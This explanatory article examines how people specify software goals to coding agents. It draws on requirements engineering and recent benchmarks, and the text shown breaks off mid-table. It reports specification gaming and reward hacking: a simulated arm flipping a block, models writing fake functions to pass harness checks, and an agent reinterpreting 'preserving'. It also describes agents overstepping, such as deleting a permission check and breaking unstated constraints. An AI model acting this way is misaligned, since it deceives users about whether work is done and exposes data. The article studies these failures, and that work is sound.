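# Specifying Software Goals to AI Agents: How Precise a Request Must Be and Where It Fails

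## How a person states a software goal to an AI agent

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop. A person who wants a program changed writes the agent a request, often a single sentence. The agent finds the relevant code, changes it and reports back. The person's intent is wider than the request because it covers everything they would accept as done, including what they did not write. The check is the test, command, proof or judge that determines whether the work counts as done. The request, intent and check can differ from one another, even for a job as small as "make this function reachable". Most failures that are not plain coding errors start with one of these differences.

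### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, handles a request. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured instruction to run something, such as a command that lists a directory. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

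Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces a short session for the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model runs the test suite, and three tests fail. It reads the source file and the test file, then edits the source file. It runs the tests again, and all three pass. Then it writes a sentence reporting the fix, and the loop ends.

Nothing in this basic loop compares the program with what the person wanted. The tests ran because the model called for them, and the closing sentence is the model's own report. Bolin notes that a question to the user ends the turn in the same way. The harness can also stop the work at a limit on turns or spending. A request like "improve this codebase" has no clear point of completion, and Anthropic recommends a budget because such a request can run for a long time.

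### What reaches the agent besides the request

In Codex, the person's request comes at the end of the opening prompt. According to Bolin, it follows model-specific instructions, tool definitions, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the user's standing instructions, and the working directory. Each message has a role that determines its priority, and the user's role ranks below those of the system and the developer. Some of an agent's behaviour therefore comes from text the person has never seen. For example, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a co-author line that appears in commits even though the user didn't ask for it.

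Most of the repository stays outside the prompt until the agent opens files. Claude Code can read the project, run any terminal command the user could run, and see the current branch, uncommitted changes and recent commits. It also loads a standing instruction file, CLAUDE.md or the equivalent AGENTS.md, and notes it saved in earlier sessions. The project's existing tests record how the code should behave and give the agent a check to run.

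A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost at this point, so even a constraint that the user stated correctly can be missing from the prompt later. It advises users to put lasting rules in the standing file.

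### Why the request is shorter than the intent

The agent can look up some of what people leave out. Anthropic tells users to treat the agent as a capable colleague and says they don't need to name the files to read or the commands to run. Other omissions are project conventions so familiar that nobody thinks of them as decisions.

A person also cannot state requirements they do not yet know. Drawing on earlier research, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *What Prompts Don't Say* that developers of applications built on language models typically begin with a short prompt, see what goes wrong and add instructions. This method misses requirements that apply only under some condition (a travel adviser should mention visas, but only for trips abroad) and those that a model rarely violates but where one violation is serious. According to Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5*, however,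 an agent with instructions that are too specific will follow them even when changing course would be better.

### Domain knowledge, specification and requirement

"Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, described this gap precisely long before coding agents existed. Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering concerned with what a program is for. Zave sums up the paper's lesson by saying that, where requirements are concerned, the environment is the only thing that matters. By environment, she and Jackson mean the part of the world that the software is supposed to affect.

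University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that takes its definitions from the 1997 paper, separates three kinds of statement. A requirement, R, expresses what the customer wants. Domain knowledge, K, describes the environment as it is whatever the software does. A specification, S, describes behaviour that a programmer can implement directly and that supports the requirement. The work is complete when

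K, S ⊢ R

which reads: if K is true and the machine behaves as S describes, then R follows.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants entries never to exceed payments, but the software cannot detect an entry. It receives signals when a coin drops and when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. "No one enters without paying" is a requirement but cannot serve as a specification, because it refers to an event the software cannot detect.

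Two facts about the turnstile close the gap. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Let E, P and C be the numbers of entries, pushes and coins so far. The alternation guarantees E ≤ P. If the software locks the barrier in time whenever P has reached C, the lock guarantees P ≤ C. Hence

E ≤ P ≤ C

and the zoo has what it asked for. Now suppose two visitors can squeeze through on one push. E ≤ P no longer holds, and the zoo loses money while the software does exactly what its specification demands.

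A false assumption in K does the same damage as a missing one. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, retell a case of Jackson's in which an airliner overshot a runway. Its software allowed reverse thrust only when sensors detected turning wheels, on the assumption that wheels turn whenever an aircraft is moving on a runway. The runway was wet, so the wheels slid without turning and the pilot could not engage reverse thrust.

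The same thing happens in ordinary code. Suppose a person asks an agent to reject expired login sessions, and the agent writes two lines of Python:

```python
def expired(session):
    return time.time() > session.expires_at
```

R is that the site turns away anyone whose session has run out. S is that the function returns true once the clock passes the stored expiry time. S entails R only if both numbers use the same unit, which is a K that nobody wrote down. Python's clock counts seconds. If the code that creates sessions stores milliseconds, the stored number is about a thousand times too large, and a session created today will expire in nearly 57,000 years. A test that sets the expiry time in seconds will still pass, because it tests S under the same mistaken assumption.

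In Zave and Jackson's terms, a request usually gives part of the requirement (R) and perhaps fragments of the specification (S). The agent has to find the domain knowledge (K) in the repository or assume it, then derive the rest of S. Godfrey and colleagues caution that the formula is a guideline and cannot be a full proof, because K and R describe a world that no model captures exactly. The formula still helps locate a fault. When the argument fails, they write, one can strengthen the specification, strengthen the domain knowledge or weaken the requirement. Here the agent could convert units inside the function or change the code that stores the expiry time. The person may well prefer one of these, but the request doesn't indicate which.

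### Left open, misstated, or not followed

That last gap is an example of underspecification, where the request leaves open a choice and the person would not accept every answer. Yang and colleagues define it as omitting essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. The inconsistency matters because a request that leaves a variable's name open is incomplete, but needs no correction if any sensible name will do.

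Misspecification is a different fault, in which the person states a requirement but gets it wrong. Someone who asks for logout "thirty minutes after login" but means thirty minutes after the last activity will get a working feature that logs people out in the middle of their work. Skill at filling gaps doesn't help the agent here, because there is no gap to fill. To catch the mistake, it would have to doubt an explicit instruction.

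An agent can also depart from a goal that the person has stated correctly. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, document a case from cattrs, a Python library that turns dictionaries into typed objects. The task asked for a method that repairs the fields that failed to convert "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already converted. The agent first designed a method that applied new data only to the failed fields, but this could lose an old error message, which the task had not asked it to keep. To save the message, the agent switched to a design in which new data could overwrite converted fields. In its reasoning, the agent called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests, so the task counted as a failure.

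Wang and Zhang analyse this with Zave and Jackson's formula. The agent had added its own premise that a field is "preserved" if it is still present in the result, and under that premise its design met the requirement. They call this pattern specification satisficing and sort the added premises into four types: that the requirement has another reading, that some cases it covers will not arise, that a weaker version is good enough, or that it conflicts with another requirement, which can take priority.

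An agent that holds such a premise will tend to approve its own work on review. In a single run on 113 tasks, telling the agent to check its plan for mistakes gave a pass rate of 44.2%, against 43.4% with no intervention. Wang and Zhang had more success when, before the agent wrote any code, they asked it to act as an adviser to the project's maintainers, report where it had departed from the task text, and then recheck each departure. Over four runs, this raised the average pass rate from 44.25% to 50.22%. Results varied by about three points between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain, although two other models also improved on the same tasks. A fuller request would not obviously have helped, because the task text already contained the necessary information.

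### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Specification gaming means satisfying the literal request or check in a way that defeats the intent. The standard example predates coding agents. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. To turn "stacked" into a number, they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting the red block onto the blue one was hard, so the agent turned it upside down, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward. A better reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but it is easy to forget one of these conditions.

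Reward hacking is the narrower term for specification gaming of the score used to train or evaluate a model. The 2018 post *Specification gaming examples in AI* treats the hacking of reward functions as one of several kinds of specification gaming, and it uses the general term only for clear hacks, not for work that is merely poor.

A flawed reward function and a flawed request to a finished model are different problems. A reward function scores every outcome, so anything its designers forget does not affect the score, and training reinforces whatever scores well. The Lego agent had no other information about the purpose of stacking. Asking a finished language model to put the red block on the blue one does not retrain it, and the model can use the ordinary meaning of the words, so it has at least a chance of supplying the condition the request left out.

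Stating a goal in a request is not completely separate from setting a reward in training. A test that the agent can run during a session acts somewhat like a small reward, because the agent can keep editing until the test passes. A model trained to pass careless tests may also carry the habits it learned into its work on a carefully worded request, and if it does, rewording the request will not fix them. How often current agents do this has to be measured.

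### Two positions on what a person can leave unsaid

One view is that capable models infer most of what people omit, so a short request is normally enough. Anthropic similarly advises users to start with what they want and then refine it. Yang and colleagues offer some support for this view. They wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products) and left different ones out of the prompts. In 41.1% of cases, the models satisfied an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time, and the strongest model tested did somewhat better than the weakest.

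The opposing view is that agents fail on the choices a request leaves unstated. On average, models met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt left it out. Their compliance with unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as their compliance with stated ones. More recent work on agents supports this view. *LHAW* (2026) traces systematically wrong assumptions to missing context, and *AM-Bench* (2026) finds that when constraints are missing or ambiguous, agents complete almost as many tasks but keep to the constraints 73 percentage points less often. The size of that drop must depend on which constraints the benchmark removes, since an agent that has no way to discover a rule can follow it only by luck.

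Yang and colleagues tested models that are now old, on writing tasks with no repository to search, so their 41.1% average is a poor estimate of what a current coding agent can infer. The gap between types of requirement may persist in newer models. The tested models guessed 70.7% of the requirements about format, where convention is a good guide, but only 22.9% of those that applied under particular conditions. More capable models should be better at inferring choices that convention or the surrounding code already settles. It is much less clear that they will be better at inferring what only the person who wrote the request knows.

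## A worked example: making one function reachable

A chain of shops runs a small web service that shows its monthly sales. Managers can open the page for any month, and other staff cannot. At some point a programmer added a function, `export_report`, that turns a month's sales into a spreadsheet file, but no other code uses it. In outline, the Python looks like this:

```python
@app.before_request
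def check_role():
    if request.path.startswith("/reports") and not current_user().is_manager:
        abort(403)

@app.get("/reports/<month>")
def show_report(month):
    return render_page(load_sales(month))

def export_report(month):
    return to_csv(load_sales(month))
```

The line above `show_report` makes the web framework run that function when a browser requests an address such as `/reports/2026-03`. Before handling any request, the framework runs `check_role`, which returns a 403 ("forbidden") error if anyone but a manager requests an address under `/reports`. No address leads to `export_report`, and no function calls it.

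The person in charge wants managers to have a download link on the report page. They tell the coding agent to "make `export_report` reachable". The person has named the exact function, but programmers use "reachable" in at least four ways, and this person would accept only one of them.

### Four readings

| Reading | What it claims | What proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Call path | In the static call graph, a chain of calls leads from a place where the program starts to `export_report` | The chain itself, with line numbers |
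| Execution | Some input makes the running program execute `export_report` | One run that does so, captured in a log or a debugger |
| Public interface | Callers outside the program have a published address or name that leads to the function | The published entry, and an outside call that gets through |
| Ordinary use | A given kind of user can trigger the function in normal use | A session with that user's permissions, starting from the pages they normally see |

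A static call graph is a map of a program's functions, with an arrow from f to g wherever the code of f contains a call that might run g. "Static" means that a tool draws the map from the source code without running it. Writing →* for any number of arrows in a row, the call-path reading claims that

e →* export_report, for some entry point e

whereas the execution reading claims that there is an input x on which the program actually runs the function.

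The `deadcode` command answers the call-path question for Go programs. The Go Blog's *Finding unreachable functions with deadcode* explains the method. The tool starts with the functions that run when the program starts, adds every function called in their bodies, and repeats this for each added function until it finds no new ones. When a call could refer to methods of the same name on several types, the tool counts a type's method only if reachable code creates an object of that type. Any function not reached by the end is dead code. According to the command's documentation from Go (2023), the `-whylive` option prints a shortest chain of calls to a chosen function, which proves that the function is reachable in the call-path sense.

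That chain doesn't prove that the function ever runs. The tool reads call statements without running them, so it counts a call even if the program can never reach it. The Go Blog acknowledges that the tool may miss functions that can never run. The tool is more reliable when it reports a function as dead, with exceptions such as functions called only from assembly code, which it cannot see. Such a report also applies to only one build configuration.

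In C programs, a function can meet either reading without meeting the other. C code often calls a function through a pointer, a stored address whose value the program sets as it runs. *Fuzzing* (2025), which uses language models to find inputs that reach a chosen function, notes that these calls can prevent static analysis from finding a complete chain of calls to a function that does run. *SeedSmith* (2026) links each pointer call to every function of a matching type whose address the code uses anywhere, which adds chains that no run will follow. Both systems then run the inputs they generate, because the call graph alone can't show whether an input reaches the function.

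The sales service has the same problem. A search for callers of `show_report` finds none, because the framework keeps the function in a table and calls it from there. An agent that trusted the search would conclude that the service's main page is dead code.

The public-interface and ordinary-use readings involve people outside the program. If an address exists but no page links to it, a manager who doesn't know the address will never use it. Ordinary use also depends on which users the person has in mind and what those users normally do, and the request includes neither.

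Security teams already need some of these distinctions. When a product contains a function with a known flaw, the supplier has to tell customers whether the flaw matters. *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gives suppliers separate codes for different reasons the flaw might not matter. One is for flawed code that the application never executes. Another is for code that runs but that an attacker cannot control; the guidance's example is a logging facility that the product calls only during installation or after a hardware fault. A third is for products with a built-in protection that blocks the attack. CISA has to keep these reasons separate because a different change to the product would make each one false.

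### Proving that a function can run, and that it cannot

Under the execution reading, the claim is that some input works, so one successful run proves it, however many other inputs fail. Disproving it requires showing that no input works, which even a million failed runs can't do if an untried input might still work.

No tool can settle the negative case for every program. Suppose one could, and take any program `q` that makes no use of `export_report`. Wrap it like this:

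```python
def main():
    q()
    export_report("2026-03")
```

Assume that `q` can end only by returning normally. The wrapped program then executes `export_report` exactly when `q` finishes, so the tool would also determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs. (Real computers have finite memory, which makes the question decidable in principle, but the number of possible states is far too large for this to help.)

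Some programs can still be proved never to run a given function. If a call graph includes every call that could happen and has no chain of calls to the function, the function never runs. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on an annual competition for harder cases, which tested 61 verification tools for C on 36,402 tasks. "Unreachability of a given function" is one of the six properties in those tasks. According to course slides from the University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2026), a tool that finds the property violated must supply concrete inputs as evidence, and one that finds it satisfied must supply facts about the program that together form a proof. A tool can also answer "unknown", which earns no points. A correct report of an error earns one point, and a false one loses 16.

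A coding agent faces no such penalty when it reports that something cannot happen. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such reports are. They took 200 warnings about possible errors in Android's device-driver code, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms, and asked OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, whether each error could occur. The agent could search the entire source tree and could abstain. It correctly dismissed 124 false alarms, but it also dismissed 18 of the 40 real bugs. When told to prioritize avoiding that mistake, it still dismissed 11.

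Li and colleagues describe a branch that looks as if it could run, but a setting in the analysed build makes its condition always false. Someone reading the code would have to find that setting to know that the branch never runs. An agent that says `export_report` "is now reachable" should therefore be able to show a run that reaches it. If the agent says that clerks "cannot reach it", it needs an argument covering every route a clerk might take.

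### Four cheap solutions

An agent could satisfy the literal request in several ways that would give the person nothing they want.

The agent could add a line that calls `export_report` once when the service starts and throws the result away. It could put the call inside `show_report` under a condition that is never true, such as `if len(month) < 0`. It could write a test that calls the function without changing the service. Or it could make a real attempt, adding an address and a link on the report page, and then try the link with a test account that doesn't belong to a manager. When `check_role` refuses the request, the agent could delete `check_role` so that the download works.

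| Cheap solution | Call path | Execution | Public interface | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call at start-up | yes | yes | no | no |
| Call in a branch that never runs | yes | no | no | no |
| Test that calls it | only if tests count as callers | only during the test | no | no |
| Link added, permission check deleted | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The weaker solutions easily pass a check with Go's tool. It treats start-up code as a starting point, so a call there makes a function live. With the `-test` option, it treats tests as starting points too. When printing call chains, the tool gives priority to those that begin in the main program over those that begin in start-up code or tests. Anyone who reads the printed chain can therefore detect a weaker solution, but a script that only checks whether the function is still dead will not.

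An agent could make any of these edits without looking for a loophole. `deadcode` prints "unreachable func", and a person clearing its warnings might want only a call path. Even then, the start-up call would be a poor solution, though it would address their request.

Deleting the permission check satisfies all four readings, because each concerns what can happen, and managers can download the file. The problem is that clerks can too, and they can now open every other report page. No definition of "reachable", however exact, will exclude this solution, so the person has to state separately what must remain impossible.

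### The same failures in published work

Fuzzing involves a very similar task. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watches for crashes. A function deep inside a library can't accept raw random bytes, so someone must first write a test harness, a small program that turns the bytes into suitable arguments, prepares whatever the function depends on and calls it. (This is unrelated to the harness around a model.) A model asked to write a test harness is therefore being asked to make one function reachable in the execution sense.

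In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how existing systems decide that a test harness is good. Three common criteria are that the harness calls the target function, that it survives a short burst of fuzzing, typically 30 to 60 seconds, and that the fuzzing exercises a growing amount of code. The team had four models write test harnesses for 85 functions from open-source C projects.

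Some of the harnesses that passed never called the real function, because the model had written a fake with the same name inside the harness and called that instead. When the models received only a task description and the function's declaration, DeepSeek V3.2 passed on 61 functions, 24 of them with a fake, and GPT-5 Mini passed on 56, 10 of them with a fake. The equivalent in the sales service would be a second `export_report` that returns an empty file, with the download link attached to it.

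More context helped some models. With header files and examples of the function in use, GPT-5 Mini's fakes fell to 5 out of 70 passes, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 6 to none. DeepSeek still had 23 fakes out of 70. The researchers then added a rule that rejects any harness defining a function with the target's name. GPT-5 Mini, again with minimal context, produced 49 valid harnesses, up from 46, because it had to try again after each rejection.

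The study describes the fakes as a way around validation. Its counts cannot show why the models wrote them, although the effect of context suggests that some models invent a function when they can't find out how to use the real one. All four models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. But the results do show that a result with no value can pass the "was it called?" criterion, and that a single extra condition can prevent this.

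Some of the harnesses that remained after the fakes were removed were still not useful. In an hour of fuzzing, 12.5% of the harnesses from the team's improved system never reached the target function, compared with 18.4% for the best earlier system. On 11 widely used libraries, the improved system found 15 real bugs and produced 43 false crashes. Many of the false crashes occurred because the harness called an internal function without first putting the library into the state that function requires, which the library's own code would never do. Calling `export_report` at start-up is a milder form of this defect, because the function runs when no user has asked for anything.

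Even a proper call doesn't show that the function did its job. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) examined 1,068 test harnesses from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, and found that 81.1% had no way to recognise a wrong result and could detect little besides crashes. That is often reasonable for a fuzzer, which is looking for crashes, but a check for crashes would miss a failure such as a manager downloading an empty spreadsheet.

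In a subtler case from Li and colleagues, execution reached the right place by the wrong path. As an alternative to letting a model judge each warning, they had the model build a test harness around the suspect code and left the verdict to a static-analysis tool. The tool accounts for every possible run of the harness, but it can overestimate the range of values that may occur, so it sometimes fails to dismiss a false alarm. Each warning described a path that untrusted data might take through a series of points in the program to the operation where the error would occur, and the harness had to preserve that path.

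For one warning, the journey passed through an optional function that the surrounding program is supposed to supply. In simplified form the code was:

```c
if (transfer != NULL)
    transfer(data);    /* a point on the reported journey */
fallback(data);        /* also leads to the reported operation */
```

The generated harness set `transfer` to null, so execution skipped that step and reached the reported operation through the fallback. The harness passed checks that its inputs kept their full range and that the analysis reached the operation. A third check caught the problem by looking for any point on the path to the operation that was unreachable while a later point was reachable. Li and colleagues note that this check tests each point separately, so it doesn't establish that any single run visits the points in order.

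They treat the null value as a construction mistake and assume throughout that the model is trying to do the task. Because the failure needs no bad faith, the case is more relevant to everyday requests. An agent could add the download link and connect it to `export_report` with the month fixed at January. The link would work and the function would run, but the function would never receive the month on the manager's screen.

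With all three checks and the analysis tool making the decision, the system dismissed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the 40 real bugs. When the model could choose the input values and nobody checked its harness, nine real bugs were dismissed, eight because the model had allowed too narrow a range of values. The safer arrangement dismissed fewer false alarms than Codex did, so it leaves people with more warnings to read.

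### Rewriting the request

Three longer versions of the request exclude progressively more of these outcomes.

The short version is: "Let managers download a month's sales from the report page, using `export_report`."

The medium version adds: "Leave `check_role` as it is."

The long version adds two sentences: "Nobody else should be able to download the file from any address. When you finish, show me a manager downloading the March file from the March page and a clerk being refused at the same address, both on the running service."

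The medium version can still expose the file, because `check_role` protects only addresses that begin with `/reports`. If the agent puts the download at `/export/2026-03`, it leaves the check untouched and gives every member of staff the file. The table lists this as a fifth low-effort solution and covers each clause separately.

| Clause | Start-up call | Never-run branch | Test only | Check deleted | Address outside the check |
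|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Make `export_report` reachable" | survives | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| "Let managers download…" (short) | excluded | excluded | excluded | survives | survives |
| "Leave `check_role` as it is" (medium) | survives | survives | survives | excluded | survives |
| "Nobody else may…" (long) | survives | survives | survives | excluded | excluded |
| "Show me a manager… and a clerk…" (long) | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded |

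The short version replaces "reachable" with a user and something that user can do. This selects the ordinary-use reading and rules out three low-effort solutions. But it doesn't cover anyone who isn't a manager, so both of the solutions that expose the file still satisfy it.

The clause about `check_role` protects a piece of code, while the "nobody else" clause protects the result the code is meant to achieve. The "nobody else" clause rules out more bad solutions. It also gives the agent more freedom, because a legitimate solution might need to edit `check_role`, for example to cover a new address.

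The demonstration, a simple completion condition, excludes every solution in the table, but sending it alone would be a mistake. It covers one manager, one clerk and one month, so an agent given only this could satisfy it with code that works for March and fails for April. The other clauses specify the general behavior that the demonstration is an example of.

### Where precision pays

The long version still leaves many choices open. Suppose six of them matter to the person. The existing code or common practice makes four of the answers fairly obvious: the form of the address, the name of the file, the wording of the link, and whether the browser saves the file or displays it. The other two depend on company policy, which is not in the repository: whether managers may export the current, unfinished month, and whether the service should record who downloaded what.

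The following calculation uses invented numbers for illustration. It assumes that the agent guesses each of the four obvious choices correctly with probability 0.95 and each of the two policy choices with probability 0.5. It also assumes that the guesses are independent and that the agent always follows what the request states.

| What the request states | Calculation | Chance that all six are right |
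|---|---|---|
| None of the six | 0.95⁴ × 0.5² | about 20% |
| The four obvious choices | 0.5² | 25% |
| The two policy choices | 0.95⁴ | about 81% |

Four sentences about the obvious choices raise the chance of success by about five percentage points, while two about policy raise it by 61. In general, stating a choice that the agent would have guessed with probability p multiplies the chance of complete success by 1/p. Here that factor is 1.05 for an obvious choice and 2 for a policy choice, so stating one policy choice helps as much as stating about fourteen obvious ones.

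Both assumptions are too simple. Agents sometimes depart from clear instructions, as the cattrs case showed. If this agent followed each stated choice 98% of the time, stating the two policy choices would give about a 78% chance of success instead of 81%. Guesses also tend to be right or wrong together. If both policy choices depended on a single fact, such as whether the company treats sales figures as confidential, the agent might get both right half the time and both wrong otherwise. With nothing stated, the chance of success would then be about 41%, and one sentence giving that fact would raise it to 81%. Neither correction changes which choices are worth stating.

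A request should therefore be most precise where the agent's default is least likely to match what the person wants, with an adjustment for how much harm a wrong guess would do. An agent may have a 95% chance of keeping clerks out without being told, but only an even chance of guessing right about the unfinished month. The expected harm of leaving out an instruction is the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the harm it would do, so the sentence about clerks is more valuable than the one about the month if exposing the figures is more than ten times as bad as exporting a partial month.

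People don't know these probabilities when they write a request, but they can often rank the choices. For each choice, they can consider whether a competent programmer new to the company, with the repository open and nobody to ask, would decide the same way they would. That programmer would name the file sensibly, but couldn't know that the accounts department objects to anyone circulating a month's figures before it has closed the books.

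## What the request must state: outcome, inputs, target and limits

Two experiments published in 2026 offer some measurements of how well agents guess what a request leaves unclear, which people otherwise judge by intuition. In each, researchers removed parts of the requests or made them vague, then scored every version of a task against the same intended result. Agents usually failed to finish when the request didn't state the outcome, and they often did the job on the wrong object when the target was vague. When the request didn't state limits, they finished about as often as when it did, but they broke rules along the way, which is hard to notice because the requested result is there.

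### Taking one part away

*AM-Bench*, from October 2026, adapts 48 tasks from two older benchmarks, including setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. Each task has a full request and six reduced ones. Each reduced request either leaves out or makes ambiguous the goal (the final result), the context (the inputs, sources and tools the agent needs) or the constraints (what the agent may open or change).

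The researchers ran five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). They made three attempts per task and version, for a total of 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs. To count as a success, a run needed both completion (the agent produced the required result through the required steps) and compliance (it broke none of the constraints in the full request).

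| Version of the request | Completion | Compliance | Success | Estimated success with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
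| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The effect is broad. Each reduced version lowered success on at least 45 of the 48 tasks.

One of the goal tasks asks for the number of lines in a file, as a single integer. The ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary" of the file. The version without a goal gives only the file's location and a list of things to leave alone. An agent can't work out from this information that it should count the lines, so it is surprising that agents ever succeeded without a goal. Presumably they could sometimes infer the goal from the tools available.

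In 80.0% of the runs without a goal, the agent kept every constraint but left the job undone. Some of those agents rightly asked what the person wanted, but the benchmark provided no answers and scored their runs as failures. The 12.5% is therefore a poor measure of how agents would do with a person available to answer.

The ambiguous goal is closer to what people write, and it made results both worse and less consistent. Over three attempts at each task, the same model and harness succeeded at least once on 39.7% of tasks with the ambiguous goal, but all three times on only 10.8%. With the full request, they succeeded at least once on 85.0% and all three times on 67.0%. One good result from a vague request is therefore weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

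One of the context tasks is a sales report that combines a policy document with rows of transactions. The full request points to the authoritative source, the tool for submitting the result and a filled-in example of the format. The ambiguous version mentions only "the available task sources". The version without context also omits the submission tool and the names of the output files. Agents searched much more when the context was ambiguous, and used about 69% more tokens (the word fragments models read and write) than with the full request. GLM-5.3 running in Codex, which the researchers examined most closely, opened a decoy source in 75.3% of the runs with ambiguous context, compared with 1.2% with the full request, on the 27 tasks with complete records.

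The researchers deliberately put decoys, in the form of adjacent and archived data, next to the real source, and ordinary work may not have any. In the sales service from the worked example, `export_report` already calls `load_sales`, so an agent has no reason to look elsewhere. If the company also kept a table of provisional figures with a similar name, the request would need to specify which data to use.

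The harness stopped any run that reached 300 seconds, but this had little effect on the comparison. Timeouts ended 3.9% of the runs with the full request and 9.5% of those with ambiguous context. Excluding them changes the success rates to 79.2% and 30.8%, respectively. Because of the limit, the benchmark contains only short jobs and can't show what happens when an agent builds on a wrong guess for several hours.

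### Rules the agent never saw

The researchers calculated the 0% success rate in the last row of the table by scoring those runs against all the constraints in the full request, including the ones they had deleted.

In the paper's own example, the reduced version adds and rewords text as well as removing it. The task is to find three slots for a meeting across time zones and draft the invitation. The full request forbids opening protected profiles, and one tool's description says that the tool exposes private information and isn't needed. The reduced version omits the ban and changes the tool's description to "Open the readiness profile for this task." It also invites the agent to use any readiness or validation material "that appears useful", and an agent that does so breaks the ban without ever having seen it.

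So the 0% results largely from the design. It does not measure how often an agent would break an unstated rule that a sensible newcomer might suspect, such as keeping sales figures from clerks.

The ambiguous version is more informative. It keeps a ban on "clearly credential-bearing or secret material" but lets the agent decide whether it needs the profile. Agents broke at least one constraint in more than half of those runs. The tool descriptions also encouraged this by presenting the restricted tools as part of submitting the result. But real projects have the same problem whenever they combine a standing rule like "be careful with customer data" with a script that has a harmless name.

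The combination of high completion and low compliance carries over best to everyday use. In the two constraint versions, 77.5% of the jobs that agents finished involved a violation, compared with 5.6% in the goal versions and 8.0% in the context versions. A person who looks only at the finished invitation would see nothing wrong with it.

The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full requests but the lowest average success rates across the six reduced versions: 17.0% for Sol and 13.6% for Luna, compared with 24.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. How agents rank on well-specified tasks is therefore a weak guide to which one handles a vague request best.

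### What answers might have been worth

Because nobody answered the agents' questions, the researchers had to estimate what answers would have changed. For each run, let J be 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it didn't, and let C be 1 if it asked for information or permission. Let F be the success rate of the same model and harness on the same task with the full request. The estimate for the run is

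J_clar = (1 − C) · J + C · F

If the agent asks a question, the run's result is replaced with the average result for the full request; otherwise, the run keeps its actual result. The gain per run is therefore C · (F − J), which is large only if agents ask questions and would have failed without answers.

The average gain was 24.1 percentage points for missing goals, the largest in the study, and just over 3 for the two constraint versions. When constraints were missing, agents had little reason to ask about rules they couldn't see. J was always 0 in these runs, so the gain of 3.2 points is the average of C · F. If agents asked about equally often on easy and hard tasks, dividing this gain by the full-request success rate of 76.5% implies that they asked a question in about 4% of runs.

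The estimate is generous because it treats the person's answer as restoring everything in the full request and doesn't count any rule the agent broke before asking. It also doesn't show the large differences between harnesses. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the reduced runs, while agents in the other three asked in 8.5 to 10.7%.

### The right action on the wrong object

In most of these tasks the agent produces a new file, and a wrong guess about the source wastes time. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tests agents on tasks where a wrong guess changes something that already exists. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. It has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known security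 flaw or a tool's documented behaviour.

The wording of the request varies along three axes. Intent has four levels, from a fully specified action to one stripped of context. Target also has four, from a unique full name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several candidates. Blast radius, meaning how far a mistake would spread and whether anyone could undo it, has two levels: a contained setting and a shared or production one. That gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. The environment and the correct action stay the same throughout.

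After each run, a program compares the environment with its earlier state. A safe success means the agent took the intended action on the intended object and did nothing more. An overstep means it changed some other object, or its action was broader or more destructive than the job required. The agents ran with confirmation prompts switched off.

The table gives rates among the runs in which the agent acted at all.

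| Axis, from first to last level | Safe success | Wrong target | Action too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, exact to vague | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
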